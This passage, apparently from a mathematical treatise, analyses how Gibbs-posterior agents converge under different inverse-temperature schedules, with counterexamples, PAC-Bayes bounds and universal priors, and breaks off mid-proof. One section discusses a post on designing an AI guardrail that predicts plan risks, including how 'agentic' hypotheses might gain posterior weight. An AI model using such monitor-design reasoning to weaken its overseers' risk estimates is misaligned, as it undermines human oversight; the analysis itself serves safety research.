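The same number comes from multiplying the probability that a policy gets lucky by the extra weight it then receives. The moment bound implies that a policy beats its value by x with probability at most exp(−2nx²), and the agent gives such a policy an extra factor of exp(βx). The product exp(βx − 2nx²) is largest at x = β/4n, where it equals exp(β²/8n). For larger x, the probability bound falls faster than the extra weight grows.

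### Growth slower than the sample size

In an infinite class, V_n → U* whenever β_n → ∞ and β_n/n → 0. We prove this by comparing the unnormalized weight of the poor policies with that of a single good one.

Fix ε > 0. Every policy outside B_ε has a value below U* − ε, and the prior weights sum to at most 1. By the moment bound, the expected total of w(π)·exp(β_n·Û_n(π)) over all these policies is therefore at most

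exp(β_n·(U* − ε) + β_n²/8n).

We take the expectation for each policy separately and add the results, so this step needs no uniform law and works regardless of how many policies there are or whether some have perfect records.

Now choose one policy π_0 with positive prior weight and a value above U* − ε/4. By the law of large numbers its average score exceeds U* − ε/2, except with a probability that tends to 0. Its unnormalized weight is then at least w(π_0)·exp(β_n·(U* − ε/2)). Dividing one bound by the other, the expected posterior weight outside B_ε is, apart from the exceptional event, at most

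(1/w(π_0))·exp(−β_n·(ε/2 − β_n/8n)).

Since β_n/n → 0, the bracket eventually exceeds ε/4, and since β_n → ∞, the whole expression tends to 0. So the posterior weight of B_ε tends to 1 in mean for every ε, and V_n → U* in mean. In an uncountable class, a single policy may have zero weight, in which case we replace π_0 with the set B_{ε/4} and its average score, using Jensen's inequality. Convergence with probability one needs a further argument, which we give later along with explicit rates.

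The condition β_n → ∞ on the schedule lets the agent overcome any prior disadvantage, and the condition β_n/n → 0 makes the advantage from luck vanish. Powers such as √n satisfy both conditions, as does n/ln n.

### Growth in proportion to the sample size

With β_n = λn, the advantage from luck no longer vanishes but stays at up to λ/8. Let the good policy π_0 have a value within η of U* and repeat the calculation. The expected posterior weight outside B_ε is now at most

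(1/w(π_0))·exp(−λn·(ε − 2η − λ/8)).

If ε > λ/8, a small enough η makes the bracket positive, and the bound shrinks exponentially. For smaller ε the bound is useless. The argument therefore guarantees only that the limiting shortfall is at most λ/8, which is 0.0125 for λ = 0.1 and 0.125 for λ = 1.

For a fixed learning rate we can replace Hoeffding's bound by the exact quantity. Define the luck-inflated value of a policy as

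(1/λ)·ln E exp(λ·u(π, X)).

The luck-inflated value of a policy π lies between U(π) and U(π) + λ/8, and it equals U(π) if the policy's utility doesn't vary. The same calculation shows that the agent abandons any set of policies whose luck-inflated values all stay below U* by some fixed margin. The danger comes from policies with highly variable utilities, whose luck-inflated values can exceed U* even though their true values are below it.

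### A row of fair bits

This example, worked out here, shows that the danger is real. Each outcome is an infinite sequence of independent fair bits. Policy j bets that bit j is 1, earning 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, so each bet has expected value 0.5. A safe policy always earns 0.6. Hence U* = 0.6, and the agent should put all its weight on the safe policy.

Let the safe policy have prior weight w_0 > 0, and let the bets have weights w(j) = c/(j·ln² j) for j ≥ 2, where the constant c makes the total weight 1. The bets' weights fall so slowly that the bets beyond index J have a combined weight of about c/ln J.

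A universal prior falls at least as slowly. A program for policy j consists of a fixed part and a description of j. Writing j takes about log₂ j bits, and encoding its length, which marks where the program ends, takes about 2·log₂ log₂ j more. The weight 2^−K is therefore at least a constant times 1/(j·ln² j). Indices with very short descriptions, such as 2^1000, have far more weight than this, which puts the safe policy at a further disadvantage.

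Consider first the bets with perfect records. After n outcomes, each bet has a perfect record with probability 2^−n, so the first one typically appears at an index of about 2^n. Its prior weight is about 2^−n, apart from a factor of order 1/n², and its score multiplies this by e^(λn). The safe policy has w_0·e^(0.6λn). The single lucky bet overtakes it if

λ − ln 2 > 0.6λ, that is, if λ > ln 2/0.4 ≈ 1.73.

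Good but imperfect records are a bigger problem than perfect ones because they are far more common. In 100 outcomes, about one bet in 25,000 wins at least 70 times, while only one in 10^30 wins every time. The imperfect records have more weight in total, so the agent fails at a lower learning rate than 1.73.

To find the exact threshold, let H_j be the number of wins of bet j and let S_n = Σ w(j)·exp(λ·H_j) be the unnormalized weight of all the bets. A single fair bit contributes an expected factor of (1 + e^λ)/2, so E[S_n] ≤ ((1 + e^λ)/2)^n. The expected odds in favour of the bets are therefore at most exp(n·r(λ))/w_0, where

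r(λ) = ln((1 + e^λ)/2) − 0.6λ.

This function is negative for small positive λ and crosses zero at about 0.82. Below that threshold the odds tend to 0 and V_n → 0.6.

Above it, the expected odds grow exponentially, but a large mean doesn't prove that a typical value is large, as the earlier example of a coin and one rival hypothesis showed. Here the huge number of independent bets makes the mean typical. Consider only the bets with indices between 2^n and 4^n. Their combined prior weight W is about c/(2n·ln 2), and the largest individual weight among them is about c/(2^n·(n·ln 2)²). Let S′ be their part of S_n. Its mean is W·((1 + e^λ)/2)^n, and its variance is at most W times the largest individual weight times ((1 + e^(2λ))/2)^n. The variance divided by the squared mean is therefore at most about

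(2/(n·ln 2))·[(1 + e^(2λ))/(1 + e^λ)²]^n.

The bracket is less than 1, so this ratio shrinks exponentially. By Chebyshev's inequality, S′ is at least half its mean except with a probability that also shrinks exponentially. The odds in favour of the bets are then at least about

c·exp(n·r(λ))/(4n·ln 2·w_0),

which tends to infinity if r(λ) > 0. The agent ends up with all its weight on bets, and V_n → 0.5.

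| Learning rate λ | Luck-inflated value of a bet | Agent's average score on past data, in the limit | Limit of V_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.597 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.717 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| Pure maximization | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Above the threshold, most of the weight is on bets that won a fraction e^λ/(1 + e^λ) of the time. At λ = 1, the agent's policies have earned an average of 0.731 on past data, which is more than the safe option's 0.6, but their expected reward on the next outcome is 0.5.

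Pure maximization fails at every sample size. With infinitely many independent bets, infinitely many have a perfect record after any number of outcomes, while the safe policy never does. The maximizer therefore follows one of these bets and has a value of 0.5. A schedule that grows faster than n also fails, because the lucky bets outscore the safe policy once β_n/n is above the threshold, and raising β_n further increases their advantage.

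Every positive learning rate λ leaves the agent suboptimal in some environment. The luck-inflated value of a fair bet, ln((1 + e^λ)/2)/λ, exceeds its true value of 0.5 for every λ > 0. If the safe policy's value lies between the two, the agent prefers the bets. For example, if λ = 0.1 and the safe policy's value is 0.512, the limiting shortfall is 0.012. The general upper bound on the shortfall, λ/8, is 0.0125 here, so it is almost exact for small learning rates.

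### When a constant learning rate is enough

Syring and Martin prove concentration for sufficiently small constant learning rates under a condition that singles out the same threshold. They compare each candidate's loss with the loss of the best candidate. If ω is the learning rate, the expectation of exp(−ω × excess loss) must be below 1 by a margin that increases with the candidate's distance from the best one. With loss 1 − u, the excess loss of a bet over the safe policy is 0.6 minus the bit. The expectation is then

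e^(−0.6ω)·(1 + e^ω)/2 = exp(r(ω)),

which is below 1 exactly when ω is less than about 0.82.

They also give a rule of thumb. If the excess losses are normally distributed with a variance of at most c times their mean, every learning rate below 2/c satisfies the condition. A bet's excess loss isn't normal, but it has variance 0.25 and mean 0.1, so c is 2.5 and the rule gives a limit of 2/2.5 = 0.8, close to the exact answer.

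In practice the designer doesn't know the threshold, because it depends on the unknown distribution P. Syring and Martin suggest a learning rate ω_n that slowly tends to zero, so that it eventually drops below the threshold, whatever its value. The inverse temperature β_n = n·ω_n then grows more slowly than n. If ω_n vanishes slowly enough, they find it has a negligible effect on the rate of concentration. A faster decline can cause a long delay. Suppose a policy is better than its only rival by 0.1 but has a program 50 bits longer, which puts it 34.7 nats behind. Ignoring random fluctuations, it catches up after about 690 outcomes if β_n = n/2, after 2,700 if β_n = n/ln n, and after 120,000 if β_n = √n. Syring and Martin also suggest estimating a suitable learning rate from the data, which avoids this delay if the estimate is reliable.

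The condition also explains why the Bayes agent can use a linear schedule, with logarithmic scores and λ = 1. For a rival Q and the true distribution P, the expected factor per outcome is

E exp(λ·(ln Q(X) − ln P(X))) = Σ P(x)^(1−λ)·Q(x)^λ.

This is below 1 for λ between 0 and 1 if Q differs from P. At λ = 1 it is at most 1, and the earlier proof that the posterior concentrates on P relies on this martingale property. For general utilities, the expected factor at λ = 1 can exceed 1. In the row of bits it is exp(r(1)) ≈ 1.02, and this 2% excess per outcome is enough to make the agent fail.

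Martin and Syring write in their overview that the learning rate does not affect asymptotic concentration, only the spread of the posterior and hence the reliability of statements about uncertainty. This holds for classes with a uniform law of large numbers, but in the row of bits the learning rate determines where the posterior concentrates. They also note that multiplying the loss by a constant changes the Gibbs posterior but not the best candidate. A threshold such as 0.82 is therefore meaningful only for utilities on a fixed scale, here from 0 to 1. If the same payoffs ran from 0 to 10, the threshold would be 0.082.

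Any constant learning rate works if the prior is sufficiently concentrated on a part of the class where average losses converge uniformly. Jiang and Tanner (2008) prove this in *Gibbs Posterior for Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Classification and Data Mining*. This part may grow with the sample, but the prior weight outside it must be exponentially small in n, with an exponent that increases with the learning rate. Near-optimal policies must also have enough prior weight. Jiang and Tanner contrast their result, which allows even low temperatures, with Tong Zhang's analysis of the general convergence of Gibbs posteriors at high temperature, meaning small learning rates. Syring and Martin credit Zhang and Olivier Catoni, among others, with establishing the Gibbs posterior as a way of learning from a loss function.

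The row of bits violates Jiang and Tanner's assumptions because its prior falls too slowly. For the omitted bets to have exponentially small total weight, we would have to keep all bets up to an index of about exp(e^(an)) for some a > 0. That is far more than 2^n bets, so many of them have perfect records and their scores do not converge uniformly.

A prior w(j) proportional to 2^−j would remove the problem for every constant λ. If C is greater than λ/ln 2, the bets after the first Cn have a total prior weight of about 2^−Cn, which is too small for even perfect scores to offset. Among the first Cn bets, the largest excess of a bet's score over its value is of order √(ln n/n), which tends to zero. Pure maximization would still fail because it ignores how small the prior weight of a bet with a perfect record is. With a prior proportional to 1/j², the agent would fail only for λ above about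 1.64, twice the original threshold. A perfect record that first appears near index J would then have a prior weight of about 1/J² instead of 1/J, so its score would have to offset a penalty of twice as many nats.

Results for dependent data also rely on limiting the class. *Gibbs Posterior Convergence and the Thermodynamic Formalism* (McGoff, Mukherjee and Nobel, 2019) proves almost sure concentration at a constant learning rate when the parameters form a compact space and the loss is continuous. The models are distributions over hidden sequences, and the posterior concentrates on parameters that minimize the expected loss plus a divergence term. So even in a compact class, a constant learning rate does not guarantee concentration on the parameters that minimize expected loss alone.

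Some failures don't depend on the schedule. In an example by Jiang and Tanner, each case belongs to one of K equally likely categories, and only one category has the label 1. A rule has a separate coefficient for each category and predicts 1 if that coefficient is positive. Under the prior, the coefficients are independent and equally likely to be positive or not. After n cases, the data have affected at most n coefficients, so the agent still guesses at random in every other category. Its expected error is at least 0.5·(1 − n/K), or 0.495 if K = 100n, while always predicting 0 would give an error of only 1/K. Changing the inverse temperature makes no difference, because no weighting of the data can provide information about unseen categories. The agent fails because the prior gives the good rules too little weight for the sample size.

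### Low temperatures in machine learning

Machine learning researchers face the same question about β_n when they train neural networks with added noise. In Langevin dynamics, the parameters move down the gradient of the training loss with added random noise whose variance is proportional to 1/β, so a large β means little noise. With suitable regularization, the long-run distribution of the parameters is a Gibbs posterior.

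Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, bound the generalization gap, the amount by which the expected error exceeds the error on the training data. For N data points and an error between 0 and 1, the average gap over the noise is at most

√((β·L_0 + ln(1/δ))/2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L_0 is the average training loss at the start. The bound holds at any time during training and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The proof uses a version of the second law of thermodynamics: as the process runs, its divergence from the long-run distribution never increases. If training starts from the prior, this keeps the parameters' distribution within a divergence of β·L_0 from the prior.

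The bound tends to zero if β/N does, which agrees with the conclusion about sublinear schedules. For L_0 = 0.5, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.05 at β = 100 and 0.50 at β = 10,000. In the row of bits with λ = 1, the agent's average score on past data exceeds its value by 0.23, so a gap of constant size at β = N can be real and not just a weakness of the proof. Harel and colleagues stress that more noise reduces the gap but not necessarily the error, because it can also increase the training error. In the extreme case, the bounded schedule, the scores are accurate but the agent makes too little use of them.

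A bound that depends only on β and the sample size cannot tell a learnable problem from an unlearnable one. Maurer and colleagues note that earlier bounds of order β/n or √(β/n) apply equally to data with random labels, so for rich classes they become vacuous once β > n. Their own bound uses the average training errors at all higher temperatures. Translated into scores, the derivative formula for log Z gives

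ln(posterior weight of π/prior weight of π) = ∫ (Û_n(π) − average score at inverse temperature γ) dγ,

with γ running from 0 to β. The integral is an area between two curves, which we call A. If π has a perfect score, then with probability at least 1 − δ its value is at least

1 − 2·(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The area is small if the average score rises quickly while γ is still low, which happens when good policies have plenty of prior weight. If a million policies have equal weight and at least one has a perfect score on 10,000 outcomes, the area is at most ln 10⁶ ≈ 13.8 even under pure maximization, so with δ = 0.05 the policy's value is at least 0.995. In the row of bits, the bets with perfect records have a prior weight of about 2^−n, apart from a factor of order 1/n. The area under pure maximization is therefore about n·ln 2, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

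Maurer and colleagues tested the idea on a network that separates handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They used 8,000 training examples and values of β up to 64,000, eight times the sample size. With the correct labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by β = 500. With random labels, it fell to about 0.1 or less only at the largest β, although the true error was still 0.5. Their computed bounds stayed above 0.5 for the random labels, as they should, and were close to the measured test error for the correct labels.

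These computed bounds are not rigorous, because practical samplers only approximate the Gibbs posterior. The researchers calibrated the bounds on the random labels, whose true error they knew, and describe the resulting accuracy as a purely experimental finding. Still, the experiment suggests that a ratio β/n far above 1 can be harmless when good policies are common under the prior.

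## How much prior weight the good policies need

The convergence results for growing schedules assume that the near-optimal set B_ε has positive prior weight for every ε > 0. Every Gibbs agent needs this assumption. The posterior multiplies prior weights by finite factors, so a set with zero prior weight has zero posterior weight at every sample size. If w(B_ε) = 0 for some ε, the posterior stays on policies that fall more than ε short of U*, and V_n never reaches U* − ε, whatever the schedule. For example, if a forecaster's prior is uniform over the shares from 0 to 0.9, V_n never exceeds U(0.9) = 0.58.

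The best policy needs no prior weight and need not exist. Under the uniform prior over shares from 0 to 1, the optimal share s = 1 has weight zero, but V_n still tends to 0.6. The limit is the same if s = 1 is excluded.

Positive weight on every B_ε is also enough if β_n grows without bound but more slowly than n, as proved in the previous section. A different proof gives an explicit bound on the shortfall at every sample size.

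### A bound for every sample size

The bound comes from PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory, which studies guarantees for predictors drawn at random from a weighted set. Alquier (2021) proves it for losses in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, following Olivier Catoni. Here is the argument in terms of utilities, with β for β_n.

Hoeffding's moment bound holds for each policy separately. Averaging it under the prior and exchanging the two averages gives

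E[∫ exp(β·(Û_n(π) − U(π))) w(dπ)] ≤ exp(β²/8n).

The calculation that showed the Gibbs posterior to be optimal works for any bounded function h of the policy. It gives, for every distribution Q over policies,

ln ∫ exp(h) dw ≥ (average of h under Q) − KL(Q, w).

Take h = β·(Û_n − U) and let Q be the Gibbs posterior G. Then take expectations over the data. By Jensen's inequality, the expected logarithm on the left is at most the logarithm of the expectation, which is at most β²/8n. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

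E[V_n] ≥ E[(average of Û_n under G) − KL(G, w)/β] − β/8n.

The quantity in square brackets is the objective that G maximizes, so it is at least as large as the same objective for any other Q. If we choose Q without looking at the data, the expected average of Û_n under Q is the average of U under Q. Therefore

U* − E[V_n] ≤ (average of U* − U under Q) + KL(Q, w)/β_n + β_n/(8n).

If an optimal policy π* has positive weight, we can put all of Q on it. The average shortfall under Q is then zero and KL(Q, w) = ln(1/w(π*)), which gives

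U* − E[V_n] ≤ ln(1/w(π*))/β_n + β_n/(8n).

If there is no such policy, let Q be the prior restricted to B_ε. The bound becomes

ε + ln(1/w(B_ε))/β_n + β_n/(8n).

For fixed ε, the last two terms tend to 0 if β_n → ∞ and β_n/n → 0. Since ε can be as small as we like, V_n → U* in mean.

The bound for a set of policies can be far stronger than the bound for a single policy. Alquier gives the example of a small neural network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1. Under a uniform prior, the negative log probability of a single network is about 693,000 nats. Even with the best β_n, the bound for 10,000 data points is then about 5.9, which is useless because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. But if one network in a billion lies within ε of the optimum, the negative log probability of the set B_ε is only 20.7 nats and the bound is ε + 0.032.

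Alquier also proves a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. For a single optimal policy, it is

U* − V_n ≤ 2·(ln(1/w(π*)) + ln(2/δ))/β_n + β_n/(4n).

### The best inverse temperature

Write a for ln(1/w(π*)). The sum a/β + β/(8n) is smallest where its derivative −a/β² + 1/(8n) is zero, so the best choice and the resulting bound are

β_n = √(8n·a) and U* − E[V_n] ≤ √(a/(2n)).

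(Alquier's finite examples print this β_n with the logarithm in the denominator, a misprint that does not affect the bounds.)

Suppose the optimal policy has a prior weight of 2^−100, so a = 100·ln 2 ≈ 69.3. At n = 10,000, the best inverse temperature is about 2,355, and the expected shortfall is at most 0.059. The version of this bound that holds with 95% probability (δ = 0.05) is 0.121 when optimized separately.

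The table compares this choice with other schedules. The last column assumes that a single rival policy, worse by 0.1, has nearly all the prior weight. If we ignore random fluctuations, the odds begin to favour the better policy when 0.1·β_n reaches 69.3.

| Schedule | β_n at n = 10,000 | Bound on the shortfall | Odds turn at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 100 | 0.694 | n = 480,000 |
| n/ln n | 1,086 | 0.077 | n = 6,000 |
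| √(8n·69.3) | 2,355 | 0.059 | n = 870 |
| n/2 | 5,000 | 0.076 | n = 1,400 |

The √n schedule is again by far the slowest to overcome a long program. The n/2 schedule does well here, but its bound never falls below 1/16.

In the worst case, the bound at 2,355 is fairly close to the actual shortfall. If the rival earned exactly 0.028 less than the optimal policy on every outcome, the data would contribute 65.9 nats, 3.4 too few to offset the rival's prior advantage. The rival would still have 97% of the posterior weight, and the shortfall would be 0.027, almost half the bound.

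The best schedule depends on the weight of a policy the designer has not yet found, but a rough guess is enough. If she plans for b nats and the policy needs a nats, the bound is √(b/(2n)) × (1 + a/b)/2. At n = 10,000, planning for 50 bits when the policy needs 100 raises the bound only from 0.059 to 0.062, but planning for 1 bit raises it to 0.30.

As Martin and Syring point out, the data carry no direct information about the learning rate, so the agent can't put a prior on it and update by Bayes' rule. Alquier describes another way to choose it from the data. For each learning rate β in a finite grid, the agent computes an upper bound on its expected loss from the scores and KL(G, w), then uses the β with the lowest bound. Choosing from a grid adds the logarithm of the number of grid values to KL(G, w) in the bound. For example, there are ten powers of e from 1 to 10,000, so a grid of those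 values adds 2.3 nats.

The rate 1/√n cannot improve in the worst case, but Alquier shows that a rate of 1/n is often possible. The condition, named after Sergei Bernstein, is that the mean squared difference between the utilities of π and π* is at most κ times the shortfall of π, for every policy π and one constant κ. With β_n = n/max(2κ, 1), the expected shortfall is then at most

2·max(2κ, 1)·ln(1/w(π*))/n.

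If the optimal policy always earns 1, the condition holds with κ = 1. The bound for the 100-bit policy is then 277/n, which is 0.028 at n = 10,000 and 0.0003 at n = 1,000,000. The general bound at n = 1,000,000 is still 0.0059. The row of fair bits also satisfies the condition. The difference in reward between a bet and the safe policy has mean 0.1 and mean square 0.26, which gives κ = 2.6 and a learning rate of 0.19, well below the threshold of 0.82.

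Lowering the prior weight increases the computation needed much more than the data needed. Ortega describes a simple way to sample from the Gibbs posterior, which is to draw a policy from the prior, accept it with probability exp(β·(its score − the best score)), and draw again if it is rejected. In the example with the single rival, the sampler at β = 2,355 almost never accepts the rival, so it needs about 2^100 draws to find the 100-bit policy. The data requirement grows with ln(1/w), but the number of draws can grow with 1/w. Ortega therefore proposes taking many steps, each with a small inverse temperature, and retraining the model that generates the candidates after each step.

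### A continuum of thresholds

Suppose each morning brings a clue z, uniform between 0 and 1, and the coin lands heads exactly when z exceeds an unknown number θ. A threshold policy t puts everything on heads if z > t and everything on tails otherwise. It loses only when z falls between t and θ, so

U(t) = 1 − |t − θ|.

Under a uniform prior on t, the optimal threshold θ has weight zero. The thresholds within r of θ have weight 2r, provided θ is not too close to either end, and their average shortfall is r/2. With Q uniform over these thresholds, the bound is

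r/2 + ln(1/(2r))/β_n + β_n/(8n).

The best radius is r = 2/β_n, which gives

(1 + ln(β_n/4))/β_n + β_n/(8n).

Apart from the term for luck, the bound on the shortfall is therefore of order (ln β_n)/β_n. At n = 10,000, its minimum is 0.0175, at β_n ≈ 640.

Alquier treats the general case under a "prior mass condition", which requires B_r to have weight at least (r/c)^d for all small r. The prior term in the bound is then at most (d/β_n)·ln(e·c·β_n/d). The exponent d is usually the number of parameters, so each parameter contributes roughly ln β_n nats before the division by β_n. If β_n is of order √n, this is about ½·ln n, the same leading term that each parameter of a smooth family contributes under the Bayes agent.

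The logarithm comes from the method of proof. If every score equalled its value, the posterior density would be proportional to exp(−β_n·|t − θ|), and the average shortfall would be at most 1/β_n. Catoni removed the logarithm by comparing the posterior with a prior that favours high-value policies. Only the analysis uses this second prior, since the agent couldn't compute it. Because the optimal threshold never loses, the Bernstein condition holds with κ = 1. Catoni's method, as Alquier presents it, then bounds the expected shortfall by 24/n for β_n = n/2, or 0.0024 at n = 10,000.

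### Program length

Under a universal prior, ln(1/w(π*)) is K(π*)·ln 2, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, the optimized bound is √(K(π*)·ln 2/(2n)), or about 0.59·√(K(π*)/n). Guaranteeing an expected shortfall of at most 0.01 takes about 3,500 outcomes for each bit of K(π*).

If θ is incomputable, no program produces the optimal threshold. Truncating θ to k binary digits gives a threshold within 2^−k of θ, and a program for it needs about k + 2·log₂ k bits plus a constant. With k close to log₂ β_n, the bound is again of order (ln β_n)/β_n. So the universal prior loses little compared with the uniform prior, even though it also covers many policies that are not threshold policies.

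Other problems need much longer programs. Suppose the clue is a whole number i with probability proportional to 1/i², and the i-th digit of a patternless infinite sequence decides how the coin lands for clue i. Then U* = 1, but no computable policy attains it. A policy that stores the first m digits and always bets on heads for later clues falls short by about 0.3/m, and its program needs slightly more than m bits. With m of order n^(1/3) and β_n of order n^(2/3), the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If the clue probabilities fell like 1/(i·ln² i) instead, the number of stored digits would have to grow exponentially in 1/ε, and the bound would shrink only logarithmically. Positive weight on every B_ε therefore guarantees convergence but no particular rate.

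### The choice of universal machine

If a change of universal machine adds c bits to the optimal policy's program, the bound becomes √((K + c)·ln 2/(2n)). This still tends to zero as n grows, but for a given n, the size of c can determine whether the bound is small enough to be useful.

Any universal machine can be modified so that the one-bit program 0 produces the policy "all on tails" and every original program runs only after a fixed 1,000-bit prefix that begins with 1. The modified machine is still universal. If "all on heads" had a 10-bit program before, it now has a 1,010-bit program and starts about 699 nats behind "all on tails". For the coin with bias 0.6, each unit of β_n recovers 0.2 nats on average. The forecaster then needs about 35,000 tosses to change her mind if β_n = 0.1·n, and about 12 million if β_n = √n.

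Since average scores lie between 0 and 1, the data can never shift the log-odds between two policies by more than β_n. At β_n = 2,355, a disadvantage of more than about 3,400 bits is therefore decisive whatever the outcomes were. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the corresponding point about prediction: for any short sequence and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation, but the influence of the machine disappears as the sequence grows. Its remedy is to put existing knowledge in front of the data, so that the sequence is never short. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* suggests supplying this knowledge on an extra input tape, which shortens the programs that can use it. It still counts the dependence on the machine among the problems of the approach. (When an agent's actions can change its environment, a bad machine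 can do permanent damage, which a later section describes.)

Supporters of Solomonoff's prior usually argue that the choice of universal machine stops mattering in the limit, and that the prior can be approximated even though it is incomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that they cannot use both defences, because no computable approximation has the same asymptotic behaviour as the original.

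In the i.i.d. case, the dilemma is less severe than for sequences in general. Convergence to U* requires only positive weight on each B_ε, and a computable prior can often provide this. Suppose there are countably many clues and the forecaster must choose a side for each. For any policy, a finite table can copy its choices for the first m clues and bet on tails for the rest. The total probability of the remaining clues tends to zero as m grows, so for every distribution P and every ε > 0, some finite table comes within ε of U*. A short program can compute a prior that gives every finite table positive weight, but an agent with such a prior converges more slowly. If a 50-bit program determines the right side for 1,000 patternless-looking clues, a prior over tables gives the corresponding table a weight of about 2^−1000 instead of 2^−50.

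### Temperature on the prior

So far, "temperature" has referred to the evidence. The Alignment Forum post *low temperature solomonoff induction* considers a temperature T on the prior instead. A program of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L/T), so that T = 1 is the usual universal prior and lower temperatures penalize length more heavily. With both temperatures, the weight of a policy is proportional to

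2^(−L/T)·exp(β_n·Û_n(π)).

A policy that is ΔL bits longer than another needs a score advantage of ΔL·ln 2/(T·β_n) to receive equal weight. Halving either T or β_n therefore doubles the required advantage. When two policies have equal scores, halving T doubles the penalty for extra length, while halving β_n has no effect.

The post's motivation is a guardrail, a system that predicts the risks of plans made by other systems. Its author supposes that some hypotheses consist of a faithful world model of more than 1,000 bits plus a goal that adds perhaps only one bit. These "agentic" hypotheses might then hold a quarter or an eighth of the posterior. A lower T would shrink their share, because each extra bit would divide a hypothesis's prior weight by 4, 8 or even 10^10 instead of 2. The table shows how these factors affect the 100-bit policy at n = 10,000, if the designer chooses the best β_n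 for each T.

| T | Factor per extra bit | Cost of a 100-bit policy, before renormalization | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 bits | 0.059 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 200 bits | 0.083 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 300 bits | 0.102 |
| 0.03 | 10^10 | 3,300 bits | 0.34 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | none |

Renormalization reduces these negative log weights somewhat. If the shortest program has L_0 bits, the normalized negative log weight of an L-bit program is between (L − L_0)/T and L/T bits. As T falls, short programs gain weight and long ones lose it. Renormalization doesn't change the difference between two programs' negative log weights, which is ΔL/T bits when their lengths differ by ΔL bits.

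For any fixed temperature 0 < T ≤ 1, every program keeps positive weight and the agent is still asymptotically optimal. The temperature may also fall with n, provided that T_n·β_n → ∞ and β_n/n → 0, because the negative log prior weight of the good policies, divided by β_n, still tends to zero. At T = 0, only the shortest program, or programs if there is a tie, has any weight, and the agent can never learn any other policy.

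A reader commenting on the post recalls a different zero-temperature rule from Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's textbook. The rule is to predict with the simplest hypothesis that matches the data. It can still learn because it discards any deterministic hypothesis that doesn't match the data before choosing the simplest of the rest. But it may learn much more slowly than the mixture. Each wrong prediction rules out at least one simpler program, and there can be nearly 2^K of those, whereas the mixture makes at most K wrong predictions.

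At temperatures above 1, the problem is instead that the weights have an infinite sum, so we cannot normalize them. A machine can read any string of m bits if the program first encodes the length m, which takes about 2·log₂ m bits. This gives 2^m programs of about m + 2·log₂ m bits, up to an additive constant, and their total weight is roughly 2^(m·(1 − 1/T))·m^(−2/T). For T > 1, this total grows without limit as m increases. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) reports a proof by Tadaki that the sum over all programs converges up to T = 1 and diverges above it. *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (2008) compares this change to a phase transition in physics.

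The post objects to lowering T mainly because doing so makes the prior depend on how we divide programs into versions. Suppose a program of L bits has k further bits that don't affect its output. We can count it as one program of L bits or as 2^k programs of L + k bits. At T = 1 the total weight is the same, because each extra bit halves each version's weight and doubles the number of versions. At T = 1/2, the second count gives 2^k times less weight, a factor of 1,024 for ten irrelevant bits. A physical law that programs can express in many coordinate systems would lose weight relative to one with a single short expression.

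Short programs can recover some of this weight. The post describes a program that searches through all versions and picks out their common result, using a fixed number of extra bits. But this requires unlimited computation and exactly equivalent versions. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* avoids the distinction by weighting each hypothesis by the probability that random sampling produces it, which counts all its programs.

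Lowering T also increases the dependence on the choice of machine. A change of machine that adds a penalty of c bits at T = 1 adds c/T bits at temperature T, so a 50-bit penalty becomes about 1,700 bits at T = 0.03. For the same reason, a dataset just large enough to identify the right hypothesis at one temperature can be too small at a lower one.

The post defends T = 1 by assuming that nothing distinguishes one infinite string of program bits from another. Each hypothesis then has probability 2^−L, and a prior that matches these probabilities has the lowest expected log loss in nats. However, at T = 1 the programs described above have a total weight of order 1/m² for each m, so their average length is a sum of terms of order 1/m, which is infinite. The expected log loss is therefore infinite under every prior, and the argument for T = 1 can rely only on differences in log loss between priors.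 *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory III* (2009) shows that for computable temperatures below 1 the corresponding average and the entropy are finite.

The remaining objections concern the guardrail's probabilities. If the data have no bearing on a claim, the usual prior might give it a probability of 50%, but at T = 0 the answer depends on which version of the claim has the shorter program. Lowering T can also shrink a risk estimate without any new evidence. If an estimate of 5% comes from a longer hypothesis that predicts the harm and a shorter one that rules it out, and the data favour neither, halving T squares the odds of 1 to 19 and the estimate falls to about 0.3%. The post concludes that a lower T might suppress agentic hypotheses but would also suppress those that predict harm, and that no temperature is guaranteed to meet both requirements.

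For an agent that only has to maximize value in an i.i.d. environment, these objections affect how fast it learns but not the limit it reaches. Two policies that behave identically on every outcome that can occur have the same value, so it doesn't matter how the agent divides its weight between them. A guardrail, however, may later face cases unlike its data, where hypotheses that agreed on all of that data give different answers. The data cannot change the odds between these hypotheses, so a one-bit difference in length leaves the odds at 2 to 1 if T = 1 and at 10^10 to 1 if T = 0.03.

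## Proving convergence with probability one

The bounds for growing schedules control the expected shortfall at each sample size, which gives convergence in mean. This does not rule out infinitely many lapses, like those of the forecaster who lapses on day n with probability 1/n. But V_n → U* almost surely under full information if the prior puts positive weight on every B_ε, β_n → ∞ and β_n/n → 0. The proof below, worked out here from standard tools, first covers schedules that grow faster than ln n and then removes that restriction.

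Fix ε > 0 and call a policy poor if its value is below U* − ε. Let S_n be the total unnormalized weight of the poor policies, the sum of w(π)·exp(β_n·Û_n(π)) over all of them. As in the proof of convergence in mean, we compare S_n with the weight of a single good policy.

### Schedules faster than ln n

Step 1. Choose π_0 as before, with positive prior weight and a value above U* − ε/4. By the strong law of large numbers, there is with probability one a sample size after which Û_n(π_0) always exceeds U* − ε/2. From then on, the unnormalized weight of π_0 is at least

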